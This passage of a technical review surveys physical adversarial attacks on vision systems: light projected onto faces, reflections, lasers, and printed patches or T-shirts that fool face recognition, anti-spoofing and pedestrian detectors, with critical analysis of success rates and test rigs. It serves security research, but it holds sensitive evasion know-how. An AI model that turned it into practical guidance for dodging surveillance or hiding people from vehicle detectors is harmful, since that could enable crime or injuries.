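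For impersonation, the program optimised the position, size and brightness of up to five round spots instead of changing pixels freely, so that the lamps could reproduce the result. The white-box target was a FaceNet model that accepted two faces as the same person if the distance between their embeddings was below 1.242. One experimenter tried to pass for four people whose starting distances from him were 1.27 to 1.37. After calibration, he spent up to ten minutes adjusting the lamps while watching the distance on a screen, feedback that someone walking past a camera would not have. The distances fell to between 1.08 and 1.23, so all four attempts succeeded, one of them only just.

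The choice of targets and threshold made the task easier. The team picked only people who resembled the experimenter fairly closely, and the threshold was loose enough that some strangers in the photograph collection matched the attackers without infrared. The paper's headline figure of over 70% comes from a simulation on photographs. In that simulation, the program found a workable set of spots for 73 to 76% of the most similar people, 47 to 48% of a middle group and 14 to 19% of the least similar group tested.

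An attacker cannot raise the power indefinitely to overcome bright surroundings. Zhou and colleagues estimated that their lamps put up to 2,100 watts per square metre on the skin, about 50% more than sunlight. The possible medical risk kept them from recruiting many volunteers, and their experimenter rested for five minutes after each minute of exposure.

### Keeping a projection on a moving head

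Unlike a cap, a projector does not move with the person. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested projected patterns on 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. Their software matched facial landmarks between the camera's view and the projected scene to place the pattern on the right part of the face. It also corrected for colour changes caused by the projector and camera.

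The pattern also had to tolerate small movements. To save time, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the simulated views into one image and computed a single loss, instead of one loss per view as in ordinary EOT. A pattern that works on this blend may not work on each view, so they included the original photograph in the optimisation. The simulated views varied the size of the face from half to double. A real person who halved their distance from the projector would also receive four times as much of its light, which the simulated resizing does not reproduce.

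Each subject made natural head movements for about 30 seconds while the camera recorded. The attacks on the open-source models FaceNet and SphereFace were white-box. The team attacked the commercial system with patterns made on FaceNet. The figures in the table are counts of attempts.

| Goal | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
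| Impersonate one of three famous people | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | – |
| Impersonate similar faces from a database | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | – |
| Dodge | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

An impersonation apparently counted as a success if any captured image passed the threshold, which favours the attacker. But the threshold was strict, at one false match in 10,000 comparisons. A stranger filmed for 30 seconds at 30 frames per second would have at most about a 9% chance of an accidental match, even if every frame were independent, so chance cannot explain the results. The 15 successes in 25 attempts against the commercial system are also good evidence of cross-model transfer, though the 95% interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 39% to 79%.

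The dodging results are harder to interpret because the paper does not say whether a dodger had to escape recognition in every frame or only in one. It also reports no trial with plain or random light, which might also have hidden some faces. Light over most of the face sometimes stopped the detector from finding it. Strong ambient light, poor focus and extreme head angles also caused failures, but the team did not measure how often. The paper gives no distances.

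Natural head movement in front of a projector is much easier to handle than walking. If a projector tracks a face perfectly except for a delay of one video frame (1/30 of a second), a person crossing its beam at 1.4 m/s moves 4.7 cm during the delay, nearly a third of the width of their face. If the person walks straight towards the projector, the sideways error disappears, but the pattern on their face keeps changing in size and brightness.

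Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, modelled the light itself more carefully. Their program combines the spectra of the projector and sunlight with the share of each wavelength that skin reflects, and simulates the camera's image processing. This should help a pattern survive a change of light, but the basic limit on contrast remains, and the calculation uses a reflectance curve for Asian skin only. The *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) reports that calibration problems were negligible in 50 physical tests. The user calibrates by lining up the pattern with the eyebrows, the corner of one eye and the bottom of the nose. The supplement gives no distances or speeds for these tests, and a pattern aligned once does not stay aligned on someone who is walking.

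### Coloured light on a photograph

If the light is the same colour everywhere, alignment no longer matters. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called AdvColor that uses such light. The attacker holds up a printed photograph of the target, as in an ordinary presentation attack, and lights it with a colour chosen to fool the anti-spoofing model, which checks whether the face is live. If the picture passes, the software checks its quality and then compares it with the stored face. This last check is easy to pass because the photograph shows the target.

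The search looks for only three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue. The attack is black-box because it uses only the model's final answer, live or fake. But in simulation it took more than 24,000 queries on average to find a colour that kept working under varied light and angles, far more than most deployed systems would allow.

For the physical test, the team printed photographs and took pictures of them with a phone on a tripod. Without the coloured light, 7% of the prints passed as live faces. In the best arrangement, 96% passed and the overall success rate was 88%. The attack worked best at 60 cm, apparently the distance from the lamp to the print. At shorter distances the paper reflected too much glare, and at longer distances the pictures became too dark. The inverse-square rule would predict a narrow useful range, since doubling the distance to 120 cm would cut the light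 on the print to a quarter.

The camera's angle affected the success rate more than the lamp's angle did. With one fixed purple light placed 30 degrees to the side, the overall success rate was 87%. Moving the camera 30 degrees to the side instead reduced it to 42%. Two of the fixed colours also fooled a second anti-spoofing model, trained on a different dataset, but only in 31.6% and 10.5% of cases.

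Of 500 pictures taken under random colours, angles and distances, 10.6% succeeded against one commercial anti-spoofing model and 3.2% against another. Cao and colleagues had not optimised the colours for these models, so the rates don't show how well a determined attacker could do. But the team describes obstacles that better colours might not remove. One model requires the area around the face to be in the picture, which reveals the edges of the paper, and one company's system often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before they reached the model.

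AdvColor is therefore a threat to an unattended door, where an attacker can hold a photograph still at a suitable distance. It does not help someone who walks through a hall showing their own face.

### Light that never touches the face

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, revived a Victorian stage illusion, Pepper's Ghost, in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image towards the audience. They put the glass between a camera and a face, at 45 degrees, so that the camera saw the face through the glass and a second person's face reflected in it. The captured image is

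I_captured = (1 − R) · I_face + R · I_ghost

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in their experiment. The reflected face therefore has to be about ten times as bright as the real one for both to contribute equally. They varied this ratio from 1 to 10. As with a projector, more light on the real face weakens the attack.

The "real" faces were motionless photographs on a laptop within 36 inches (91 cm) of the camera, and no living person took part. The table gives results for 100 videos, with thresholds set for a false match rate of 1%. A video counts if at least one sampled frame was matched to somebody else.

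| Model | Frames matched to the reflected person | Frames matched to an unrelated person | Videos with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0% | 22% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0% | 27% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 19% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.46% | 81% |

ArcFace never recognised the person whom the attacker had chosen, although it looks by far the most vulnerable when results are counted by video. Almost all its errors were matches to someone who appeared in neither picture, which would be of little use to an impersonator with a particular target. The per-frame rates combine every strength of reflection, including none, so they probably understate the effect of the strongest setting. On the other hand, a false match rate of 1% is a hundred times more lenient than the threshold in the projector study.

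Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that the attack evades anti-spoofing models, which accepted roughly 80 to 96% of frames when the reflection was strong. But the same models accepted 90 to 95% of the laptop photographs with no reflection. A photograph on a screen is itself a presentation attack, so the models were already failing without the reflection. Two of the three models accepted fewer frames as the reflection grew stronger.

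The experimenters argue that living subjects would not change their main conclusions. This seems too confident. A real head turns and changes its distance from the glass, so its features stop lining up with the reflection. Its brightness also depends on the room, whereas the experimenters could set the brightness of the laptop.

The glass sends its light into the lens instead of onto the subject, but it has to stand in the camera's line of sight. A laser can do the same from far away, because its beam spreads very little. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues), also presented at NDSS in February 2025, combines laser light with a printed patch to attack the cameras of self-driving vehicles. The patch is harmless until the light reaches the camera and puts coloured stripes across the image. Together, the patch and stripes make the model miss an object, detect one that isn't there or mislabel one.

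The attack's average success rate at 50 m was 91.9%. An earlier patch, triggered by sound that disturbed the camera's image stabiliser, reached 59% at 7 m. The two triggers distort the image differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of range. Still, 50 m is far beyond any distance reported for light projected onto a face. A projector's light has to be bright enough to show against the ambient light on the subject, and it spreads as it travels. A laser beam that enters the lens directly largely avoids both problems.

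At long range, an attacker has to keep the beam on a small lens that may be moving. The team lists ambient light, the angle of the beam and the vehicle's speed among the factors the attacker cannot control. Light also scatters inside the lens in ways that are hard to predict. Modelling this scatter from real camera frames raised the average success rate from 41.8% to 94.4%. The team assumes the attacker knows which camera the vehicle uses and has advanced knowledge of its vision models, but suggests relying on cross-model transfer where the exact model is unknown.

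*L-HAWK* attacked the recognition of road scenes, so its success rate is weak evidence about attacks on face recognition. For dodging, an attacker may not need a pattern. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier device by Yamada and colleagues that shone infrared straight at the camera to interfere with its sensor. Light from such a device would need to be brighter than light from the scene only at the lens, but an operator watching the video could see that something was wrong.

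## Patches and clothing against person detectors

Person detectors draw boxes around the people in a frame without identifying them, for example to count visitors, raise an alarm in a closed area or make a car brake. If the detector misses someone, any later step that relies on its boxes can't process that person. An operator will notice a dazzled camera, but may not notice that one person has no box.

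### Hundreds of boxes and one threshold

An attacker can evade a face recogniser by lowering one similarity score, the one for his own stored face, but a person detector scores him many times. The version of YOLO that Eykholt and colleagues attacked predicts five boxes for each cell in a 19 × 19 grid, so someone who covers 4 by 10 cells has about 200 boxes centred on him. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a class score for "person". The software multiplies the two scores and discards every box whose product is below a threshold, often 0.5. The detector still reports a person if even one of the 200 boxes stays above the threshold.

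The software then merges duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the most confident box, deletes others that overlap it too much and repeats this with the boxes that remain. It measures overlap as intersection over union:

IoU(A, B) = area shared by A and B / area covered by A or B

The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. This step always keeps the best box of each cluster, so it can remove duplicates but never all the boxes around a person.

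In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack all these stages together. One part of their loss lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, another shifts the boxes away from the true position, and a third penalises overlap between confident boxes. They expect the third part to make boxes suppress each other. But boxes that move apart are more likely to survive the merging, so this part probably helps mainly by lowering confidence, which also reduces the penalty. Leaving out any of the three parts made the attack weaker, as measured by how far it lowered average precision (AP). But scattering the boxes also lowers AP.

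AP normally counts a box as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Suppose a patch leaves one box around the upper 45% of a person. Its IoU is 0.45, so AP records both a missed person and a false alarm, although a car would still brake. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, therefore count a person as hidden only if no box touches them at all. Their loss is the highest value of

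objectness × person score × IoU with the true box

among the ten most confident boxes. When they tried to reduce the overlap alone, it fell only to about 0.6 and the detector still found the person.

The new measure has a strict test for whether a person is hidden, but it counts a whole image as a success if even one person in a crowd passes that test. In tests on eight image collections, mostly recorded from cars, patches of random noise counted as successful in 16 to 23% of images, depending on the detector. The best-known early patch, from 2019, reached only 19 to 32%, which would have looked moderately effective without the noise patches for comparison. The patch that Cao and colleagues optimised on one detector reached 31 to 56% on seven others.

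The attacker's main advantage is that a body has more room for a pattern than a face. The 24 cm square print that Yan and colleagues used has more than seven times the area of the forehead stickers described earlier. But many person detectors partly cancel this advantage by shrinking the whole frame, often to about 416 pixels across, whereas a face recogniser crops the face before it resizes the image. At 5 m, the idealised camera records the print at 46 pixels a side, but only 10 remain after the frame is shrunk. The forehead sticker covers 25 by 11 camera pixels at that distance, and the face crop preserves them, so the smaller pattern reaches its model with more detail.

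### Cardboard, a patch beside the target and a T-shirt

In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022) credit Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé with the first patch attack on an object detector. Thys and colleagues pasted a pattern onto people in photographs and adjusted it to lower the highest objectness score, then printed it on a small piece of cardboard that a person held in front of the body. Eykholt and colleagues had used a similar method to lower the scores of the many boxes around a stop sign.

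*On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) showed that a patch does not have to be on the person to work. Its white-box patch against YOLOv3 raised the detector's error over all objects in the image and attracted most of the candidate boxes to itself. At the confidence threshold normally used for live video, the patch cut mean AP across all object classes from 40.9% to 7.2%. The paper's conclusion compares "single digit" results with an unpatched score of 55.4%, but that score comes from a much lower threshold, at which the patched result was 13.8%.

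The patch measured 80 to 120 pixels a side in a 416-pixel image, or roughly 4 to 8% of its area. In live webcam trials, a printed version also suppressed detection of moving objects as long as the patch itself stayed still. It had less effect on distant objects, where "distant" apparently means far from the patch in the image. When Lee and Kolter placed the patch at the side, they had to enlarge it to suppress distant detections, and it failed against the highest-confidence detections. They published pictures of these trials but no success rates. A fixed patch near the lens would avoid the problems of cloth and walking, but a person crossing a hall cannot keep a patch there.

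Cardboard stays flat, whereas a shirt folds differently with every step. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (the 2019 T-shirt study) addressed this with a thin plate spline, a formula that bends a flat sheet smoothly so that chosen points land in given places. For each coordinate, the new position of a point p = (x, y) is

T(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ · U(|p − pᵢ|), where U(r) = r² log r

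The first three terms shift, stretch and tilt the whole sheet, and the sum adds local bends around the anchor points pᵢ. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the team found realistic values by filming someone walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard. The corners of the squares showed how the cloth moved between frames. The program applied such deformations to the adversarial pattern during optimisation, which extended expectation over transformation from rigid changes to folds.

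The finished shirt evaded YOLOv2 with a success rate of 74% in digital tests and 57% in physical ones, apparently counted over video frames. The 2019 cardboard pattern, printed on a shirt, reached 18%. The comparison shows that a pattern made for a flat board can lose most of its effect on cloth, but it does not isolate the effect of the folding model, since the two patterns also differ in other ways. The wearer of the improved shirt would still be detected in 43% of frames, which would set off an alarm that reacts to a single detection.

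Researchers at Facebook also printed patterns on clothing and tested them on a range of detectors. Nguyen and colleagues describe the patterns' transfer between models as great. Lei and colleagues report a narrower result from the same work, in which the patterns transferred well between detectors that share the same underlying network but poorly between one-stage detectors such as YOLO and two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Lei and colleagues' account matters more to someone who does not know what software a camera runs.

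### From one metre to nine

Most of the measured success against person detectors comes from within a few metres. *MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested patterns displayed on a tablet at a volunteer's chest, using a phone to take photographs from 1 to 4 m away. At 1 m, with the volunteer facing the camera, an *MVPatch* pattern hid the volunteer from YOLOv2 in 71.67% of images, compared with 63.46% for the 2019 cardboard pattern. In a separate test of head-on and turned poses, the *MVPatch* success rate was 39.5% for the head-on pose at 2 m. Across all distances and angles, the two versions of *MVPatch* averaged only 22.6% and 26.3%, and the 2019 pattern averaged 13.57%.

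An ordinary picture on the same tablet counted as a success in 5.03% of images, so the optimised patterns clearly had an effect. But the test conditions favoured the attack. YOLOv2 was one of the detectors used to make the patch, and the confidence threshold was 0.75, so a person detected with a confidence of 0.7 counted as hidden. A screen also emits its own light and does not fold as clothing does.

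Two of the older patterns that Zhou and colleagues tested worked best at 2 m and less well at shorter and longer distances. Lu and colleagues had suspected that altered road signs also work best at a particular distance. In the test at different angles, the volunteer turned while the tablet kept facing the camera, and success still fell, so the loss came from the changed view of the body rather than from foreshortening of the pattern. A pattern on a passer-by's shirt would turn with the body, and both effects would then reduce success.

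Yan and colleagues also found a preferred distance, but they tested too short a range to support many conclusions about surveillance. They photographed their 24 cm print at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 m, and they describe it as robust to changes in distance. They call 1.5 m typical of far-range surveillance, but it is clearly much too close for that. At 0.5 m, the idealised camera captures a strip only about 56 cm high (assuming a frame of 1,080 rows), so most of the body is out of view. The weaker result at that distance may be due to this unusual view as much as to the size of the patch.

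*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a defence benchmark, covers a more useful range. It includes 30 kinds of patch photographed at 3, 6 and 9 m, under five levels of light and from many angles. The paper reports that AP rose from 60% to 85% with distance, which means the patches were less effective from farther away. The text gives the range as 0 to 9 m, but the stated test distances begin at 3 m, so the 60% probably belongs to 3 m.

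Two further gaps in the reporting make the size of the recovery uncertain. The team gives these two values in a passage about testing defences but does not say whether a defence was running. If one was, the rise in AP reflects both the defence's performance and the patches' weaker effect at a distance. The team also gives no AP at each distance for people without patches. Detectors usually find distant people less reliably, so the rise is good evidence that the patches lost effect, but 25 points may understate the loss. The 540 frames amount to 18 per kind of patch, too few to cover all combinations of distance, light and angle, so the result describes the patches as a group.

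Attacks on infrared cameras may work at somewhat longer distances. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) optimises the outline and position of patches on the body, and reports a success rate of 77.25% at 6 m, lower than at 4 m. An outline is coarser than a printed texture, which may help the attack work at the longer distance. The two experiments used different cameras, detectors and patches, so this rate does not show that infrared attacks are generally stronger.

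### A car approaching from 20 metres

Cao and colleagues filmed continuously from an approaching car instead of at separate distances. They attached a patch printed on A4 paper to the chest of a person who stood still facing the road, then drove towards the person from 20 m away at about 7 km/h. A phone inside the car recorded at 30 frames per second. With a blank sheet in place of the patch, the detector found the person reliably, with confidence above 0.9.

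With the patch, the small detector YOLOv4-tiny failed to detect the person from the time the car was 4 m away until it reached them. The longest unbroken failure lasted 69 frames, or 2.30 seconds. In the same set-up, the longest failure was 0.40 seconds with the 2019 cardboard pattern, and 0.30 and 0.17 seconds with two later patterns. For a car, unbroken duration is a better measure than the share of frames missed, because the car would have many chances to brake if the failures were scattered over the approach.

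At 7 km/h, a car takes about ten seconds to cover 20 m, so the person was hidden continuously for only the last quarter or so of the approach. Cao and colleagues say they concentrated on close range because successful attacks at longer distances are unlikely to cause significant safety risks. That holds for a car creeping forward or starting from rest. At 50 km/h, however, a car covers 4 m in about 0.3 seconds and needs well over 10 m to stop, so it must detect a pedestrian well before a patch that works only within 4 m takes effect.

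Tracking could also compensate for the missed detections. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for up to about three seconds, as noted in the road-sign tests, which is longer than the 2.30 seconds measured here. A car that had tracked the pedestrian from 20 m to 4 m might therefore keep braking for them. The test ran detectors on recorded video, without a tracker or a car that could react. It also used one standing person, and the paper reports no repeated drives. The result is convincing evidence that one detector can miss a person at close range, but weak evidence that a car would hit someone.

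### Why coarse patterns last longer

Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, so fine stripes fade before broad ones do. For smooth stripes that repeat every p millimetres, averaging over a width of w millimetres leaves this share of the original contrast:

contrast kept = sin(πw/p) / (πw/p)

The share is close to 1 when the stripes are much wider than the averaged area, and falls to 0 when one full repeat fits inside that area. The table applies the formula to the idealised camera with its frame shrunk to 416 pixels, so each pixel covers about 14 mm of clothing at 3 m, 29 mm at 6 m and 43 mm at 9 m. "Lost" means that a repeat spans fewer than two pixels, too few to record the stripes.

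| Pattern repeats every | Contrast at 3 m | Contrast at 6 m | Contrast at 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 66% | Lost | Lost |
| 6 cm | 91% | 66% | Lost |
| 12 cm | 98% | 91% | 80% |

Real software often resizes images with bilinear interpolation, which can skip some of the original pixels instead of averaging them all. Fine stripes may then turn into false, coarser ones, which are just as useless to an attacker. A telephoto lens or a detector with a larger input increases all these distances but doesn't change the order of the patterns.

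An optimiser can set roughly two independent values per repeat in each direction, so a coarser pattern leaves fewer values to adjust. A 40 cm square print has about 710 values if its finest detail repeats every 3 cm, but only about 44 if it repeats every 12 cm. With so few, the optimiser may not find a pattern that overcomes a confident detection. A pattern designed for long range therefore has to leave out detail that would have made it more effective near the camera.

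### Designs for longer range

Lei and colleagues let the optimiser find this balance. Their program splits the patch into coarse and fine components with a Fourier transform, multiplies each component by an adjustable weight and turns the result back into an image:

P′ = FFT⁻¹(θ · FFT(P))

Here P is the patch, FFT the Fourier transform and θ the set of weights. The program first converts the colours into separate brightness and colour channels. During training, it pastes the patch onto people of many sizes and adjusts both the pixels and the weights. Fine components disappear on small people, so this should favour coarse ones. In the study, a person is small if they fill less than 30% of the image height and large if they fill more than 60%. For someone 1.7 m tall, these limits are about 5 m and 2.5 m from the idealised camera.

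The next table gives the shares of people whom YOLOv3 missed in the digital white-box tests.

| Patch | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.26% | 13.61% | 20.69% |
| Random | 23.62% | 16.60% | 25.01% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 96.98% | 92.52% | 83.03% |
| With frequency weights at first | 96.75% | 96.41% | 87.21% |
| With frequency weights throughout | 94.29% | 90.88% | 77.70% |

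The weights cut the share of small people whom the detector still found from 17% to 13% and barely reduced the attack's success on large people. This is a useful but modest gain, and the older patch already worked well on small people in these tests. Pasting a small patch into an image reproduces the loss of pixels but not the effects of printing, folds and changing light, so the high success rates do not hold for a camera at 5 m.

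The best version used the weights only in the first seven rounds of training. Lei and colleagues explain that using them longer suppressed too much detail and weakened the attack, which fits the argument about lost choices. However, the four success rates in the table's last row, including the overall rate, are almost identical to those the paper reports for the best patch after JPEG compression. Two are the same and two differ by 0.01 points. One set may have been copied by mistake, so the size of the penalty is uncertain.

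*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* addresses the same loss of detail with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels treated as one unit. Like the frequency weights, superpixels restrict the patterns an attacker can use, but averaging damages those patterns less.

Another approach is to include distance in the loss. FDA ("full-distance attack"), from Cheng and colleagues' 2024 work on evading pedestrian detectors, averages a combination of class score and box overlap across simulated views, according to Cao and colleagues. Averaging over distances discourages patterns specialised for close views, but it may also weaken the attack at 1 m while improving it far away. Cao and colleagues note that averaging over boxes takes considerably more computation than attacking only the strongest box.

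In their tests on image collections, an FDA patch made for YOLOv5 hid at least one person in 29 to 53% of images, clearly more often than random noise did. They did not break these results down by distance and left FDA out of the drive, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well FDA works at the range it was designed for.

Their own method simulates distance by padding: in about half of the training steps, it places a photograph on a much larger blank canvas, so that each person fills a smaller part of the frame. Combined with the new loss, padding raised average success on seven high-resolution driving datasets from 36–57% to 45–66%, depending on the detector used to make the patch. Because this comparison combined both changes, it does not show how much padding alone contributed. In the drive, even this patch worked continuously only at close range.

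A simpler way to gain range is to print the pattern larger. A print twice as wide covers the same number of pixels at twice the distance, provided the optimiser enlarges its details too. The torso soon limits the size of the print, and bystanders more easily remember a garment covered in large, high-contrast shapes.

### The cost of looking ordinary

Zhou and colleagues measured how much weaker a patch becomes when it has to resemble a chosen picture. They added a penalty for differences from the picture and increased its weight in steps. As the similarity score rose from 36 to 81 out of 100, the detectors' average AP rose from 32.3% to 39.7%, meaning the attack weakened. Patches that didn't have to resemble a picture left an average AP of about 25%. Feedback from 20 participants suggested that people noticed little improvement in naturalness beyond a score of 75, so the team stopped near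 that point.

The penalty for looking natural can be much larger. In digital tests by Zheng and colleagues, detectors without a defence kept an AP of 71 to 73% against two patches that generative models had designed to look natural, while three conspicuous patches reduced it to between 34 and 44%. The natural-looking patches were harder to remove, however. NutNet, the best defence overall, raised AP by only 7 to 10 points against them, compared with 31 to 38 points against the conspicuous ones. The natural-looking patches were still weaker with NutNet in place, leaving AP at about 81%, compared with 68 to 80% for the others.

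Distance weakens patches but also makes them harder to find. Cao and colleagues tested NAPGuard, software that searches images for adversarial patches. Its average precision was 99% on ordinary low-resolution photographs of people but only 43 to 58% on driving images, where people and patches take up less of the frame. An operator watching a large area may therefore depend more on distance weakening the patch than on software finding it.

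## Test rigs for distance, angle and motion

Filming a volunteer in a patterned shirt at 2 m and again at 8 m changes the volunteer's pose, the hang of the cloth and the direction of the light as well as the distance, so a drop in the attack's success has several possible causes. A test rig keeps as many of these conditions as possible fixed while the experimenter varies one. Five recent studies tried different ways of doing this.

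### Cardboard figures with a screen

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a rig that uses life-size cardboard figures of six celebrities instead of volunteers, and a flat screen in front of the figure instead of a printed patch. The screen can show one patch after another in the same place, at the same size and in the same laboratory light. The team filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above and below. A black screen and a screen of random noise served as controls.

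The detector was YOLOv2, for which the team had optimised its patches. As distance increased, its scores for the figures generally fell even without an adversarial pattern, and the patches had less effect. But at some distances the score jumped for no reason the team could identify. An experimenter who tests only at 3, 6 and 9 m could mistake one of these jumps for the trend.

A flat figure is also a poor model of a turning body. From 45 degrees, the cardboard and the screen both look 29% narrower, so the patch still covers the same share of the figure. A real person at that angle shows a shoulder and a side that the patch does not cover. The rig therefore probably makes patches look more robust to angle than they are. When the team tested the patches on real people, they failed in most of the positions where the wearer had shifted or turned the patch. The team also tested the physical patches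 on detectors other than YOLOv2, but judged the transfer too weak to report.

The rig allows a fair comparison of individual patches, but not necessarily of the methods that produced them. In digital tests, YOLOv2's AP was 25% with the published cardboard pattern from 2019, and 22% and 16% with the team's two new patches. It was 45% with a patch the team made using the 2019 method without the printability term. The two patches made with nearly the same method therefore differ by 20 points, more than the published pattern differs from either new patch, so a fair comparison of methods needs several patches from each.

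### The same sweep on a computer and in a room

Digital tests are much cheaper than physical ones, so it is useful to know which digital results hold in a real room. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) compared the two kinds of test directly in *Breaking the Illusion*. They filmed a scene of seven objects, including a cup, a tennis racket and a picture of a person, at a fixed exposure with a webcam that the paper identifies. Their main patch used Lee and Kolter's approach, which was designed to suppress detections of objects elsewhere in the scene.

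The physical and digital results agreed fairly well on rotation. In both, the patch worked up to about 40 degrees of rotation around two axes, but only up to about 20 degrees around the third, apparently the camera's line of sight. The digital patch was stronger throughout.

Real and digital changes in light gave very different results. Digital brightening left the patch's effect intact, but in the room the patch stopped working completely once parts of the image were overexposed. Under a coloured lamp, mean AP was 0.40 in the room and 0.14 in the digital version, where a small neural network set the colour changes to imitate the lamp. The network had only 23 training images and matched the lamp poorly, so a better simulation might narrow the gap. But a lamp lights each object differently, and no colour change applied to the whole image can reproduce that.

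The overexposure result reflects the camera setting more than the effect of bright rooms. The brightest light measured 61 lux, dimmer than the lowest level in the 2019 eyeglass tests, and it overexposed the image only because the exposure was fixed. A camera with automatic exposure would normally have adjusted.

Schack and colleagues also tested a type of patch that has to overlap its target. Brighter light strengthened it against most objects but weakened it against the tennis racket. The detector's average confidence in the racket was 0.09, 0.13 and 0.38 in three experiments that used the same patch size and, apparently, the same standard conditions. Smaller differences between test conditions could therefore be due to the set-up.

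Printing can weaken an attack even when the distance and light stay the same. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) optimised patches for five objects and, with the camera at half a metre, compared the patches' digital and printed effects. The table gives the YOLOv3 detector's confidence in each object.

| Object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
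|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The printed patch made only the cup much harder to detect, and the detector was slightly more confident about the plant with the patch than without it. A related attack on Faster R-CNN lowered average confidence from 0.98 to 0.77 digitally, but only to 0.93 in print. Biton and colleagues ran both attacks with the default settings of a public software library. Schack and colleagues point out that DPatch, the attack on YOLOv3, had originally been tested only digitally. The comparison therefore shows only how badly an attack can transfer without careful preparation.

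To explain the loss, the team reports that 99% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the prints. That figure means little, because 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. A more informative measure is the largest change in any pixel, which averaged 221 brightness levels for the prints and 75 for the unchanged scene. Printing therefore added errors beyond ordinary camera noise.

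### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

Digital tests usually paste a flat patch onto a photograph, which ignores how the patch would sit on a real surface. Yuan and Zhang (2026) tried to preserve this geometry in *AdvScene*. Their software builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from many photographs, attaches the patch to an object in the model and draws the result from new viewpoints. To check the model, they stuck printed patches on seven real objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each object and recreated each view in software.

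The attack was white-box and was designed to make an image classifier give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The table shows the share of images in which it succeeded.

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Flat overlay | 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
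| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The flat overlay predicted 60% success in close views from a steep angle, where the real patch almost never worked. Modelling the surface in 3D reduced the average prediction error for a row from the overlay's 19 percentage points to 6.

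Yuan and Zhang emphasise a different figure, the 99.30% agreement between the model and the photographs. This compares only the overall success rates in the last row, where overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Guessing 45% every time, without looking at the images, would score 99.7% on the same measure. Beyond 3 m, where surveillance cameras mostly work, the model overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points. In the photographs taken at steep angles, success also jumps oddly, from almost none within 1 m to 67% at 1 to 3 m. Most of the images in these two rows may show different objects, which would mix the effect of distance with that of the object.

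A 3D model has the advantage of producing many views. The team generated 2,457 views for each of 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, changing one variable at a time. Patches optimised without EOT worked in almost no view other than the one they were made for. Most of EOT's benefit came from simulating changes in position, angle and size. Simulating blur, noise and compression alone helped very little. Penalties for unprintable colours and sharp edges also made little difference to where a patch worked.

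In the driving scenes, the attack's strength changed unevenly as the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. The evidence for these scenes is weaker because the photographs validated the model for a classifier at up to 3 m, while the driving tests used object detectors and a car's camera captures most signs from farther away.

### Optimising in front of the camera

An attacker can optimise a pattern using photographs from a real camera instead of predicting what the camera will record. Biton and colleagues projected a pattern onto an object, photographed it, used the detector's response to adjust the pattern and projected it again. Each step therefore included the errors introduced by the projector, surface and lens. In the laboratory, this lowered YOLOv3's confidence to 0 for a stop sign, 0.15 for a cup, 0.16 for a model car and 0.26 for a potted plant. With printed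 patches on the same objects, its confidence was between 0.65 and 1.00.

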